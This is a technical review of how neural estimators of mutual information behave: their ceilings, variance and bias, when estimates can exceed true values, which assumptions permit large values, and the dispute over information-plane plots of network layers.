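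With the perfect critic for NWJ, true pairs score 14.8. The estimate is 14.8 nats in 99% of samples and about −85 in most of the others. The average is the true value, 13.8, so the estimator is unbiased, but it is one nat too high almost every time. A lower bound that holds in expectation can therefore fail in almost every sample.

The same thing happens whenever MI is large. Any group of pairs contributes to the average of the ratio in proportion to its frequency among true pairs, so a good estimate of the average requires shuffled pairs that look like typical true pairs. A shuffled pair looks like this with a probability of roughly e^−I.

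### Exponential variance, and clipping as a remedy

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that the average of the true ratio over n shuffled pairs has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n. The proof is short:

1. The ratio r has an average of 1 over shuffled pairs, so its variance there is the average of r² minus 1.
2. Averaging r² over shuffled pairs gives the same result as averaging r over true pairs, because r is the factor that converts one distribution into the other.
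3. The average of r over true pairs is at least e raised to the average of ln r, and the average of ln r is the MI.

When the MI is 10 nats and the critic is perfect, an NWJ estimate from 64 shuffled pairs has a variance of at least 344, which is a standard deviation of about 19 nats. For DV, this minimum variance holds only in the limit of large samples. Keeping the variance constant requires a sample that grows exponentially with the MI. A less accurate critic can reduce the variance, but it gives a looser bound on the MI.

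Poole and colleagues measured this trade-off on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors. With the perfect critic, NWJ was unbiased but varied widely when the MI was large and the batch small. InfoNCE varied little, but its bias grew with the MI. They also proposed a family of bounds between the two, with a ceiling of ln(K/α) for a chosen α between 0 and 1. They then trained critics and tuned each method's settings, with batches of up to 512. For a true MI of 10 nats, InfoNCE gave 6.0, NWJ 8.0 and the intermediate bound 8.9. When they mixed the coordinates of Y and cubed the results, which leaves the MI unchanged, the estimates fell to 4.8, 6.9 and 8.2.

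Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits the exponentials in the DV formula:

SMILE = E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[clip(e^T, e^−τ, e^τ)].

The clip function replaces values below e^−τ with e^−τ and values above e^τ with e^τ. The variance of the average is therefore at most (e^τ − e^−τ)²/(4n), whatever the MI is. The paper's Theorem 4 omits the square. A smaller τ reduces this bound but may increase the bias.

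On a 20-dimensional Gaussian task with 10 nats of MI and batches of 64, they report the following errors:

| Estimator | Size of bias (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.89 | below 0.01 |
| NWJ | 2.97 | 99.0 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The NWJ variance is only a rough figure, because the paper gives a mean squared error of 28 for the same setting, and mean squared error cannot be smaller than variance. SMILE's small bias grew to about 2.2 nats for both settings of τ in the version with cubed values.

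SMILE's full name puts "Lower-bound" in quotation marks, and its estimates can indeed exceed the true mutual information. In the million-code example, mismatched pairs should contribute nothing to the average of exponentials, but clipping at τ = 5 raises each pair's contribution from 0 to e^−5. Even with a perfect critic and unlimited data, SMILE then gives 18.8 nats when the true value is 13.8.

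Later tests found errors in both directions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, trained critics on batches of 128. On Gaussian data, InfoNCE levelled off at about 7 bits, which is log₂ 128, while SMILE began to overestimate at high MI. When they passed X and Y through separate random neural networks, all the estimators underestimated the MI of the original data. They suggest that these networks, which are not fully invertible, destroyed some of the information. A researcher who doesn't know the true MI therefore cannot assume that SMILE errs in a particular direction.

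Song and Ermon also ran tests that don't require knowing the true MI. In one, two independent images, each paired with its own top rows, should have twice the MI of one image paired with its top rows. The critic-based estimates passed this test only when very few rows were visible. As the number of rows grew, the estimate for two images approached the estimate for one. Saturation produces this pattern because an estimate already at its ceiling cannot double.

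### How an estimate can exceed the true value

The variance results apply to a fixed critic, but training selects the critic that gives the highest estimate on the available data. Suppose X and Y are independent and a large network trains repeatedly on the same 10,000 pairs. It can memorise them, scoring each pair in the dataset s and every other pair 0. On the training data, the DV estimate is then s, which can be any number, although the true MI is zero. NWJ can also rise without limit, and InfoNCE rises to ln K. On new data, the same critic scores every pair 0, so the DV and InfoNCE estimates are both zero.

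Much of the early testing could not reveal this problem. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an infinite dataset and no overfitting in their experiments. Abdelaleem and colleagues object to the common practice of drawing a fresh batch at every training step, because real datasets are often small and it makes estimators look better than they are.

Scoring the critic on pairs held out from training removes the error due to memorisation, but the rare pairs are still missing. In the million-code example, a critic that gives matching pairs a score of 20 and all others 0 has a true DV bound of 13.8 nats, almost exactly the MI. But a sample of 10,000 new shuffled pairs contains no match 99% of the time, and the estimate is then 20 nats.

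*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) is more optimistic. It shows that MINE's estimate is at or below the true MI in the limit of large samples, and infers that MINE is unlikely to overestimate. This inference is unsafe unless the sample is much larger than e^I, which in the example means many more than a million shuffled pairs.

Held-out InfoNCE estimates are safer. Their expected value is at most the MI, and if the critic's scores stay within fixed limits, so does the estimate from each batch. A researcher can then average the estimates over many separate held-out batches and subtract a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality to get a high-confidence lower bound on the MI. This bound is less than ln K.

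### What the 2020 Gaussian experiment shows

McAllester and Stratos compared these estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, correlated to give a true MI of 4.13, 18.41 or 106.29 nats. Training lasted 3,000 steps, with a new batch of 128 pairs at each step. The table gives the final estimates in nats.

| Estimator | True MI 4.13 | True MI 18.41 | True MI 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
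| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| NWJ, critic trained as a classifier | 1.50 | 5.55 | 13.41 |
| InfoNCE (CPC) | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Between InfoNCE and NWJ | 2.77 | 8.18 | 10.45 |

Some estimators in the table differ only in how they train the critic. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) separates training the critic from calculating the estimate. DV, NWJ and InfoNCE each use a single formula for both steps. MINE uses the DV formula for the estimate but smooths the training updates with a moving average over past batches. The estimator in the fourth row trains the critic to classify pairs as true or shuffled, then puts the critic's scores into the NWJ formula.

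InfoNCE stopped at 4.85 nats, its maximum for a batch of 128 (ln 128). DV, MINE and NWJ gave much higher estimates of 34.56, 50.46 and 61.96 nats. The published limit on guaranteed bounds is 14.7 nats for a single batch of 128 and 30.7 nats for the 384,000 pairs used in training (3,000 × 128). The larger sample therefore explains part of the excess over ln 128, but all three estimates are too high even for 384,000 pairs.

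The three estimates don't contradict the theorem, which limits only guaranteed bounds. The memorising critic and the million-code example show that DV and NWJ come with no guarantee. All three estimates lie below 106.29, but the method didn't ensure that they would.

McAllester and Stratos also chose the learning rate, network size and other settings that brought each method's final estimate closest to the known MI, which is impossible when the MI is unknown. They warn that the high values are not representative, because DV, MINE and NWJ were very unstable and often failed from numerical overflow or underflow.

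A better critic would not have fixed DV. At 106.29 nats, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, and the perfect critic's scores can be calculated from the Gaussian formula. Shuffled pairs would score about −439 on average, and in most batches none of the 128 would score above −200, so the DV estimate would be more than 300 nats. The NWJ estimate would be about 107 nats, but it would be close to the truth only because the batch lacks the extremely rare pairs that give NWJ its enormous variance. The 61.96 in the table therefore depends on an imperfect critic and on tuning, and it is poor evidence of how DV would perform on data with an unknown MI.

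### Three limits that are easy to confuse

Poole and colleagues found that no estimator combined low variance with accurate values at high MI, and took this as support for the theorem. The theorem is compatible with this result but doesn't predict it. The ceiling of InfoNCE, the variance of NWJ and DV, and the limit on guaranteed bounds have different causes and remedies.

The InfoNCE formula puts a ceiling on the estimate that depends on the number of candidates, so a larger batch raises the ceiling even if the dataset stays the same.

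The variance result applies to NWJ and DV when the critic is accurate. Their estimates then vary widely from sample to sample, but the result sets no maximum on them. Clipping reduces the variance but can introduce bias. Using more shuffled pairs also reduces the variance, but the number needed grows exponentially with the MI.

The theorem's limit depends on the total number of independent samples, so larger batches and clipping can't raise it. If an InfoNCE estimate levels off at 4.85 nats in a study with a million independent pairs and batches of 128, the cause is the batch size, because the theorem's limit for a million pairs is 32.6 nats.

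## Which assumptions allow large values to be measured

At least one estimator has come within 2% of a true MI of 106 nats, using a sample that could not guarantee more than 31 nats without assumptions. Such results rest on assumptions that the sample alone cannot confirm. An investigator may assume that a model fits the data's density well, that the density changes smoothly, that the dependence involves only a few dimensions, or that one variable has a known distribution. Knowing a distribution in advance is the most demanding of these, but it can make 1,000 trials enough to guarantee more than 60 bits of MI.

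### A good model of the density

The estimate of 106 nats came from the difference-of-entropies estimator, which McAllester and Stratos proposed alongside their theorem. It needs no shuffled pairs. One model, q(x), is trained to predict X without Y, and another, q(x|y), is trained to predict X from Y. A model's cross-entropy is the average of −ln q over the data, the same loss used to train language models. The estimate is the first model's cross-entropy minus the second's.

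Each cross-entropy is easy to measure because it is a plain average of −ln q, without the exponentials that make critic-based estimates depend on rare pairs. If −ln q always lies between 0 and F, the average over N new samples is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. For F = 1,000 nats and 99% confidence, this margin is 16 nats with 10,000 samples and 1.6 nats with a million. The margin shrinks as 1/√N even when the cross-entropy is very large.

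But a cross-entropy is not an entropy. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, start from the identity that it equals the entropy plus the KL divergence of the data from the model. With unlimited test data, the estimate is therefore

I(X;Y) + D(p(x)‖q(x)) − D(p(x|y)‖q(x|y)),

where the last term is an average over y. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If the model without Y is 20 nats worse than the best possible model and the model with Y is 5 nats worse, the estimate is 15 nats too high. More test data would not reveal the error, because it would only measure the two cross-entropies more precisely.

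The error can be large. Suppose a good pseudorandom generator expands a 128-bit seed into a 10,000-bit string X, and Y is a copy of X. The MI is at most 128 bits. Without Y, no practical model predicts X better than chance, so the cross-entropy is 10,000 bits. With Y, a model can copy the string and reach a cross-entropy of zero. The estimated MI is the difference, 10,000 bits. To rule out such an error, an investigator would need a large lower bound on the entropy of X, which the theorem shows can't be obtained from samples.

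When the models do fit, the estimator works well. In the 128-dimensional Gaussian test with a true value of 106.29 nats, the difference of entropies gave 104.18, while the best critic-based estimate was 61.96. It also gave 18.38 for a true value of 18.41 and 4.19 for a true value of 4.13, so it can err in either direction. However, McAllester and Stratos again tuned the settings against the known answer, and they used Gaussian models for Gaussian data.

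They also tried logistic models, which have the wrong shape, and got 104.16 nats. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the two divergences in the formula are equal and cancel. Given Y, each coordinate of X is still Gaussian, only narrower, and the best-fitting logistic distribution fits a narrow Gaussian exactly as badly as a wide one. There is no reason to expect the two divergences to be equal for real data.

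For text, McAllester and Stratos used a recurrent language model as q(x) and a translation model as q(x|y). They estimated 120.34 bits of MI between related news articles and 54.72 bits between English sentences and their German translations. They trained the article models on 68,348 pairs, for which the assumption-free limit is 39 bits. For shuffled pairs, whose true MI is close to zero, the estimates were −2.38 and −2.64 bits. MI cannot be negative, so these estimates are below the true values, and the estimator is therefore not an upper bound.

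The shuffled pairs show that the two models perform about equally well when Y is useless, but they do not test whether q(x) is good enough when Y is useful. A weak language model may fail to predict a minister's surname from the first name unless it is given the related article. The estimate counts this improvement as information from Y, although a better model would have predicted the surname without Y. The pseudorandom string would also pass the shuffling test, because both cross-entropies would be 10,000 bits for shuffled strings and the estimate would be zero.

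One way to reduce the error is to make the two models' errors similar. Ni and Lotz argue that entropies from separately trained models give a highly biased MI, so they train a single normalizing flow to estimate both entropies. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns data into Gaussian noise, and the density of a data point follows from how much the network stretches or compresses the space around it. The flow models X given Y when the connections from Y are switched on, and X alone when they are switched off.

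*Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) instead transforms X and Y with separate flows, which leaves their MI unchanged, until the pair is close to a distribution whose MI has a formula, such as a correlated Gaussian. If the fitted distribution has consistent marginals, the error is at most the KL divergence of the transformed data from the fitted distribution. But separate flows cannot simplify every kind of dependence. Suppose X is Gaussian and Y equals X with its sign flipped at random. Both variables are already Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the Gaussian formula gives zero, even though Y determines the absolute value of X.

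A guarantee requires limits on how badly the models fit. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) proves that, for any pair of properly normalised density models, the bias of the MI estimate after training is the difference between the two models' KL divergences, so a high-probability limit on each divergence limits the bias. These limits must come from assumptions about the true densities, because using samples to measure a divergence would again require knowing an entropy.

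### Smooth scores

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, offer another way to compare distributions. Gaussian noise is gradually added to the data, and a network learns to remove it. In doing so, the network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data and points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, use scores to estimate MI. In the conditional version of their method, a network learns the score of the noisy X both with and without access to Y. If Y is irrelevant, the two scores are the same. Otherwise they differ, and the squared difference, added up over all noise levels, gives the MI:

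I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ E‖s(x_t|y) − s(x_t)‖² dt + I(X_T;Y).

Here x_t is X after noise has been added for a time t, the integral runs from 0 to T, and the noise is scaled so that the factor is ½. The last term is the information about Y that remains at time T, which is negligible if T is large enough.

The estimate replaces the true scores with learned ones. The network's error cancels if it is the same with and without Y, but otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

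Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBridge*, replace the gradual noising with random paths from each x to its partner y. They compare the average direction of travel for true partners with that for shuffled partners. Their formula has no leftover term, and they call the estimator unbiased, but a footnote limits this claim to networks that have learned the directions perfectly. The method also requires the variables to have finite means. It failed on the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean because its tails are too heavy, until they applied a transformation that shortens the tails.

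Foresti and colleagues analysed how the error of MINDE's conditional version depends on the sample. Let Δ be half the squared difference between the two score errors, averaged over the data and added up over time. The error in MI is then at most

Δ + 2√(I·Δ),

where I is the part of the MI that the integral covers. Their bound on Δ shrinks as the sample grows and does not involve the MI explicitly. For a given Δ, the error therefore grows only with the square root of the MI. They conclude that the required sample grows less than linearly with the MI. This holds if the permitted error is a percentage of the MI, but for a fixed error in nats their bound requires a sample that grows at least in proportion to it.

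The result assumes that the variables are bounded and that the scores are Lipschitz, meaning that they change from point to point no faster than some fixed limit. Foresti and colleagues stress that the Lipschitz assumption matters because this limit depends on the MI. When Y nearly determines X, the distribution of X given Y is very narrow and its score very steep. For a single Gaussian pair without noise, the steepness is e^(2I), where I is the MI in nats, so 10 nats gives a steepness of about 485 million. If 120 pairs share 100 nats equally, the steepness is only about 5. The method can therefore handle a large total more easily than a large amount in any one coordinate.

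The distribution of each variable matters too. In one test, X and Y each had 64 dimensions and the true MI was 128 nats. From 100,000 training pairs, MINDE recovered about 100 nats when the data were Gaussian, but only 50 when each coordinate was rescaled to be uniform. The rescaling is reversible, so it changed neither the MI nor the dependence between X and Y. The estimate dropped because the score of a uniform variable is not Lipschitz at the edges of its range.

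A further loss occurs at the very start of the diffusion. The error bound becomes useless at time zero, so the integral has to begin at some small time t₀, and whatever information the noise has destroyed by then is missing from the estimate. For a Gaussian pair, even a perfect network would give

−½ ln(1 − ρ²e^(−t₀))

instead of the full MI, if T is large. Foresti and colleagues illustrate the loss with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to 10.0 nats. The formula gives 3.5 nats for t₀ = 0.001 and 5.8 nats for t₀ = 0.00001. An earlier start recovers more of the information but exposes the network to steeper scores, roughly 1,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

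### Why diffusion estimators do not refute the theorem

Foresti and colleagues write that their experiments show generative estimators, which model the data's distribution instead of training a critic, "escape the curse" of McAllester and Stratos's theorem. Franzese and colleagues make a similar argument from theory. They say the theorem does not limit MINDE's guarantees because MINDE is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

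Both are right that the estimates can exceed the logarithmic limit. An estimate of 100 nats from 100,000 pairs is far above 28 nats, the most that anyone could guarantee from such a sample without assumptions. MINDE also lacks InfoNCE's built-in ceiling. But these estimates carry no guarantee, so they don't contradict the theorem.

The theorem also constrains estimators that are not lower bounds. Suppose MINDE were guaranteed to be within 5 nats of the true MI with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Subtracting 5 nats from each estimate would give a distribution-free lower bound, which Theorem 1.1 limits to 28 nats for 100,000 pairs, so the estimates could rarely exceed 33 nats. An estimator that often returns 100 nats from this many pairs therefore cannot have this guarantee.

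MINDE would fail on the twin from the short proof if the twin were built from a list of ten billion pairs of the 64-dimensional Gaussian data. This twin has at most 23 nats of MI, yet more than half of its samples of 100,000 pairs look just like Gaussian ones. MINDE would give around 100 nats for those samples, more than 70 nats too high.

The smoothness assumption excludes this twin because the twin's score is extremely steep around each of the ten billion spikes in its density. A network that can represent only fairly smooth scores will miss the spikes, so using one amounts to assuming there are none. This assumption is often reasonable for physical measurements, but it is harder to justify for data that may contain encrypted or pseudorandom parts.

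### Dependence in a few dimensions

High-dimensional data make MI hard to measure even when it is small. Learning the density everywhere can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues avoid this by assuming that X and Y depend on each other only through a few hidden, or latent, variables. Their critic compresses X and Y each into a short list of numbers and scores a pair by comparing the two lists.

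Their most striking result is an estimate of 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 sampled pairs, when X and Y each had 500 dimensions and the true MI was 4 bits. The conditions were favourable, because all the dependence came from ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, with 0.4 bits per pair, which fixed random networks spread over the 500 dimensions. The result overcomes the difficulty of having more dimensions than samples. It does not show that low-dimensional structure lifts the logarithmic limit, because the assumption-free limit for 256 sampled pairs is 23 bits, well above the 4 bits being measured. Most of their tests involve only a few bits, and they describe the method as working up to about 10 bits.

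The protocol has checks that most estimators lack:

1. Split the data into γ equal subsets, for each γ from 1 to 10, and train a critic on each subset.
2. During training, track the estimate on held-out pairs. Stop where it peaks, and record the estimate on the training pairs at that point.
3. Repeat with longer lists of numbers in the critic until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the estimates against γ. If the bias is proportional to one over the sample size, it is also proportional to γ, and the points lie on a straight line.
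5. Extend the line to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report the value there with a prediction interval.
6. If the plot curves too much, drop the largest values of γ and fit again. If only γ up to 5 remains, report that the estimate is unreliable.

Step 2 reports the training estimate even though a critic can memorise its training pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out estimate tends to be too low, and that stopping at its peak limits the memorisation. Their argument assumes that the critic is already close to the best possible one. They report that the procedure never significantly overestimated MI in their experiments, but this does not make the result a lower bound.

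The prediction interval covers the scatter around the line but not every source of bias. With 16,384 pairs from the same 500-dimensional test, the estimate was 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, so the interval missed the true value of 4. The curvature check can also pass when the estimate is wrong. In a task with a true MI of 1.02 nats, where spirals distorted the data, a small critic gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats and the check passed. A wider critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. Applying the protocol to another estimator, GAN-DIME, with 256 pairs gave 1.14 ± 0.15 bits instead of 4, and the check passed again. The researchers now recommend a second check, for points that lie systematically below the line.

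The number of samples the method needs depends heavily on the number of latent dimensions. For Gaussian latent variables, Abdelaleem and colleagues derive an optimistic minimum sample size for detecting any MI. When the total MI is 4 bits, their formula gives about 1 sample for 10 latent dimensions, 550 for 100 and 18,000 for 500. The minimum rises because the same information is spread over more and weaker correlations. Accurate estimates need many more samples. With 100 latent dimensions, their critics recovered only part of the 4 bits even from about 100,000 pairs, and with 500 dimensions the estimates stayed far below the true value.

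A method that doesn't use the low-dimensional structure can fail badly on the same data. Two versions of MINDE, given 16,384 pairs with ten latent dimensions, estimated 131 and 412 bits instead of 4. MINDE uses a diffusion model, which has to learn all 500 dimensions of X, including everything unrelated to Y, and small differences between the two learned scores add up.

### A secret drawn from a known set

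Sometimes the investigator controls one of the variables. Suppose a program draws a 64-bit secret Y uniformly at random, feeds it into a system, and records the output Z. The investigator trains a decoder to recover Y from Z, freezes it, and tests it on 1,000 new, independent secrets. The decoder recovers 990 of them exactly.

The entropy of Y is 64 bits by construction, so only H(Y|Z) remains to be estimated. Fano's inequality gives an upper bound on it from the decoder's error rate e:

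H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where M is the number of possible secrets and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability e. The right-hand side is the cost of correcting the decoder. It takes h(e) bits on average to say whether the guess is right, and when it is wrong, at most log₂(M − 1) further bits to say which other secret is correct.

Ten errors in 1,000 independent trials give an observed error rate of 1%, but the true rate could be higher. The exact binomial method puts its upper limit at 2.0% with 99% confidence. The two terms are then 0.14 and 1.29 bits, so H(Y|Z) is at most about 1.4 bits. Subtracting this from 64 bits gives a lower bound of about 62.6 bits on the MI. The assumption-free limit for 1,000 samples is 27 bits.

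| Secrets recovered out of 1,000 | Upper limit on the error rate | MI certified (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 63.7 |
| 990 | 2.0% | 62.6 |
| 900 | 12.5% | 55.5 |
| 500 | 53.7% | 28.6 |

The sample is needed only to estimate an error rate, so the certified value does not grow with the logarithm of the sample size. If each secret were 10,000 bits long and the decoder recovered all 1,000 secrets, the same calculation would certify about 9,954 bits.

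This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to estimates made from samples alone. Someone who saw only the 1,000 pairs could not rule out that the secrets came from a list of a million, in which case the MI would be at most 20 bits. The investigator can rule this out only because they know how the program draws the secrets.

In the difference-of-entropies estimate, the known value of H(Y) replaces one of the two cross-entropies. Subtracting the other cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the conditional entropy, from this exact value gives a valid lower bound on the MI. A poor decoder makes the bound smaller but doesn't invalidate it.

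Fano's inequality can give a bound far below the true information when guesses are nearly right. Suppose a decoder always recovers 63 of the 64 bits and guesses the last one. It gets the whole secret right about half the time, and if it does so in 500 of the 1,000 trials, the inequality certifies only 28.6 bits. Because the bits of the secret are independent, the investigator can instead apply the inequality to each bit separately and add the results. This certifies about 58 bits when the 1% risk is divided equally among the 64 error limits.

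The guarantee holds only if the secrets are as random as assumed. If the program generates them from a 32-bit seed, their entropy is at most 32 bits, and the certificate of 62.6 bits is false. The trials would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, since the chance of a repeat in 1,000 draws from four billion seeds is only about 1 in 8,600. The same problem arises if people choose the secrets, as with passwords, because some choices are far more common than others.

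A secret that nobody drew at random, such as a customer's medical history, has unknown entropy, so the logarithmic limit applies again unless another assumption replaces known entropy.

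## Claims about what a network's layers encode

Plots of how much information a layer holds about its input usually show a few bits. For many networks the true value is infinite, so the plotted number reflects the measurement method, and a larger sample would not correct it. Claims about labels are easier to support, because a label with few values has little entropy and a probe can establish a lower bound that covers most of it. But the raw input contains at least as much information about the label as the layer does, so even a valid lower bound may reveal little about the network.

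### Where finite values come from

A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input X always gives the same representation T. If X is continuous and T varies continuously with it, the mutual information I(X;T) is typically infinite. For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let T be 2X. If both ranges are divided into k equal intervals, the interval that contains T identifies the interval that contains X, so the binned variables share ln k nats. Binning cannot increase mutual information, so I(X;T) is at least ln k for every k, and is therefore infinite.

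Text and digital images are discrete, so the MI between an input X and a layer's representation T is finite. Since T is a function of X, H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). As long as no two inputs share a representation, H(T) equals the input's entropy H(X), so training doesn't change I(X;T).

A curve that rises and falls during training therefore needs another explanation. A popular estimator divides each neuron's range into bins and computes the entropy of the binned activations. Suppose a single neuron computes T = tanh(wX), where X is uniform between −1 and 1 and w is the neuron's weight. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, but it is invertible, so I(X;T) is infinite for any w other than zero. Thirty equal bins give these estimates:

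| Weight w | Where the activations fall | Binned estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | the four middle bins | 1.9 |
| 1 | 24 of the 30 bins | 4.5 |
| 100 | almost all in the two outermost bins | 1.2 |

If training increases w, the estimate first rises and then falls, even though one could recover X exactly from T at every stage. The estimate therefore wrongly suggests that the neuron gains information about its input and then loses most of it.

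Adding noise to T also gives a finite value, but the value depends on the amount of noise. If T is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the MI is ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²), which is 2.3 nats for σ = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for σ = 0.01. This MI is a property of the network if the network always runs with the noise, but if a researcher adds the noise only to take the measurement, the MI belongs to a different network from the one being studied.

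### The information-plane dispute

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed describing each layer by two numbers, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), where Y is the label. Two years later Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on a simple two-class task and plotted these numbers against each other during training, in what they called the information plane. As *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) summarises their account, both numbers rise in a first phase, then in a second I(X;T) falls while I(T;Y) stays about the same. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression discards irrelevant details and explains why networks perform well on new data.

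Their task had only 4,096 inputs, each a string of 12 bits, so I(X;T) could be at most 12 bits. It would have stayed at 12 throughout training if the layers always mapped different strings to different activations.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected that compression depends on the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* recounts 2018 experiments on handwritten digits that found no compression phase with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU activations therefore do not pile up at an upper limit as tanh activations do. In 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to every neuron, which made the MI finite, and found that their estimates of it fell as the representations of each class clustered more tightly. Bernhard Geiger's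 2022 review concluded that many information planes show geometry rather than information, because common estimators respond to how tightly the activations cluster.

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested whether representations with low MI also form tight clusters. They trained about 500 models with eight architectures on five datasets. Some models added Gaussian noise whose size the network learned for each input, and others used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1. Adilova and colleagues prove that such dropout makes I(X;T) finite for smooth activation functions like tanh, if the input has a bounded density and a bounded range. The relation between MI and clustering was nonlinear, and its direction reversed in some training settings. One reason is that strong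 noise lowers the MI without drawing the clusters together, as their simulation illustrates.

Learned noise also makes it possible to bound the information from above, which is necessary to support a claim that a layer has discarded its input. The researcher knows the distribution of the noisy representation for each input, and so can compute its KL divergence from any reference distribution for the input's class. Averaged over inputs, this divergence is at least I(X;T|Y), the information about the input that remains once the label is known. A sample average can still be too low if it misses rare inputs with very large divergences. For the dropout models, Adilova and colleagues used the difference-of-entropies estimator, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI.

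### Binary networks with a finite answer

Nothnagel and Geiger avoided infinite values of I(X;T) without adding noise by using networks in which each neuron in the measured layers outputs either 0 or 1. A layer of d neurons then has at most 2^d output patterns, and I(X;T) equals H(T), which is at most d bits. They estimated H(T) with the plug-in estimator.

First they tested the estimator on synthetic vectors of up to 20 independent bits, with 1,000 samples each time. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about seven or eight bits and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. With 20 fair bits the true entropy is 20 bits, but nearly every vector in the sample is unique, so the estimator treats the sample as 1,000 equally likely values.

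T then also seems to determine any label perfectly, as in the earlier example of independent variables with a million values each. Saturation therefore holds the estimate of I(X;T) down at log₂ N and pushes the estimate of I(T;Y) up to H(Y), whether or not the network has learned anything.

A layer with k possible activation patterns requires, in theory, a sample of at least the order of k²/(log k)². From this, Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that about 800 samples are enough for seven neurons and 10,000 for ten. By this standard, earlier studies measured layers with far too many patterns for their sample sizes. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020) measured binary layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million patterns, on a dataset with tens of thousands of images. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) used activations with 8 bits of precision. A layer of eight such neurons has about 10^19 patterns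 and would need about 10^35 samples. A layer that uses only a few of its patterns needs far fewer, but nobody knows in advance whether it does.

Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups. They used Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 12-bit task and three sets of small images. The set-ups differed in architecture and in weight decay, which penalises large weights. The layers they measured had at most ten neurons.

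Compression was common, with MI at the end of training at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of the experiments. In one network trained on handwritten digits, MI ended slightly above log₂ 10 (3.3 bits), which suggests that the layer by then produced roughly one pattern for each digit.

This differs slightly from the second phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. In the training runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the MI was highest in the first epoch, or pass through the data, so it did not rise first. They suggest this is because random initial weights produce random patterns of zeros and ones, which have high entropy. In ordinary networks, small initial weights leave the activations in a few bins, so a binned estimate starts low and rises as the weights grow.

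Compression did not consistently go with better performance on new data. For each architecture and layer, Nothnagel and Geiger correlated the final MI with validation accuracy. Of the 19 rank correlations, 12 were significantly positive, meaning networks with more information about the input were more accurate. Four were significantly negative, as the compression theory predicts, and three were not significant. The values ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Two of the positive correlations come from layers slightly too wide for their sample.

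A layer can lose information it needs for the task as well as irrelevant details. In one study, strong weight decay lowered both MI and accuracy in a small network trained on pictures of clothing. The study is good evidence against a general link between compression and performance in very small layers, but it can't settle the question for language models, whose layers have thousands of neurons.

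### The regions of a ReLU network

Ordinary ReLU networks also contain a discrete variable that requires no bins. Each neuron is either on or off, and outputs zero when off. Inputs with the same on–off pattern form a region where the network is a linear function plus a constant. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) labels each input with its region, Π, and estimates I(Y;Π), the MI between the region and the class, by counting.

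I(Y;Π) is finite, but it is not the same as I(Y;T). The two are related by

I(Y;T) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T).

The second term on the right is the information about Y that the exact activations add once the region is known. The third is the information about Y that the region adds once the activations are known, which can be nonzero because inputs from different regions can have the same T. Either term can be larger, so I(Y;Π) can be above or below I(Y;T).

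Counting works only if most regions contain several samples. The paper therefore reports the occupancy, which is the number of regions containing data divided by the number of samples. When it is close to 1, nearly every sample has its own region and the estimate approaches H(Y), whatever the network has learned. This happened with two networks on a breast-cancer dataset with 114 held-out samples, where the occupancy was 0.90 and 0.96. Standard bias corrections did not help. Where occupancy exceeded 0.9, one correction subtracted 5.4 bits on average, making the estimates negative, and the others left them within 0.07 bits of H(Y).

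The paper's remedy is to merge regions where the network computes almost the same linear function. On handwritten digits reduced to 10 to 20 dimensions, merging lowered the estimate to 0.27 to 0.43 bits below H(Y) for layers of 15 neurons. With 50 neurons, the estimate was at most 0.004 bits below H(Y), because almost every region had a different function.

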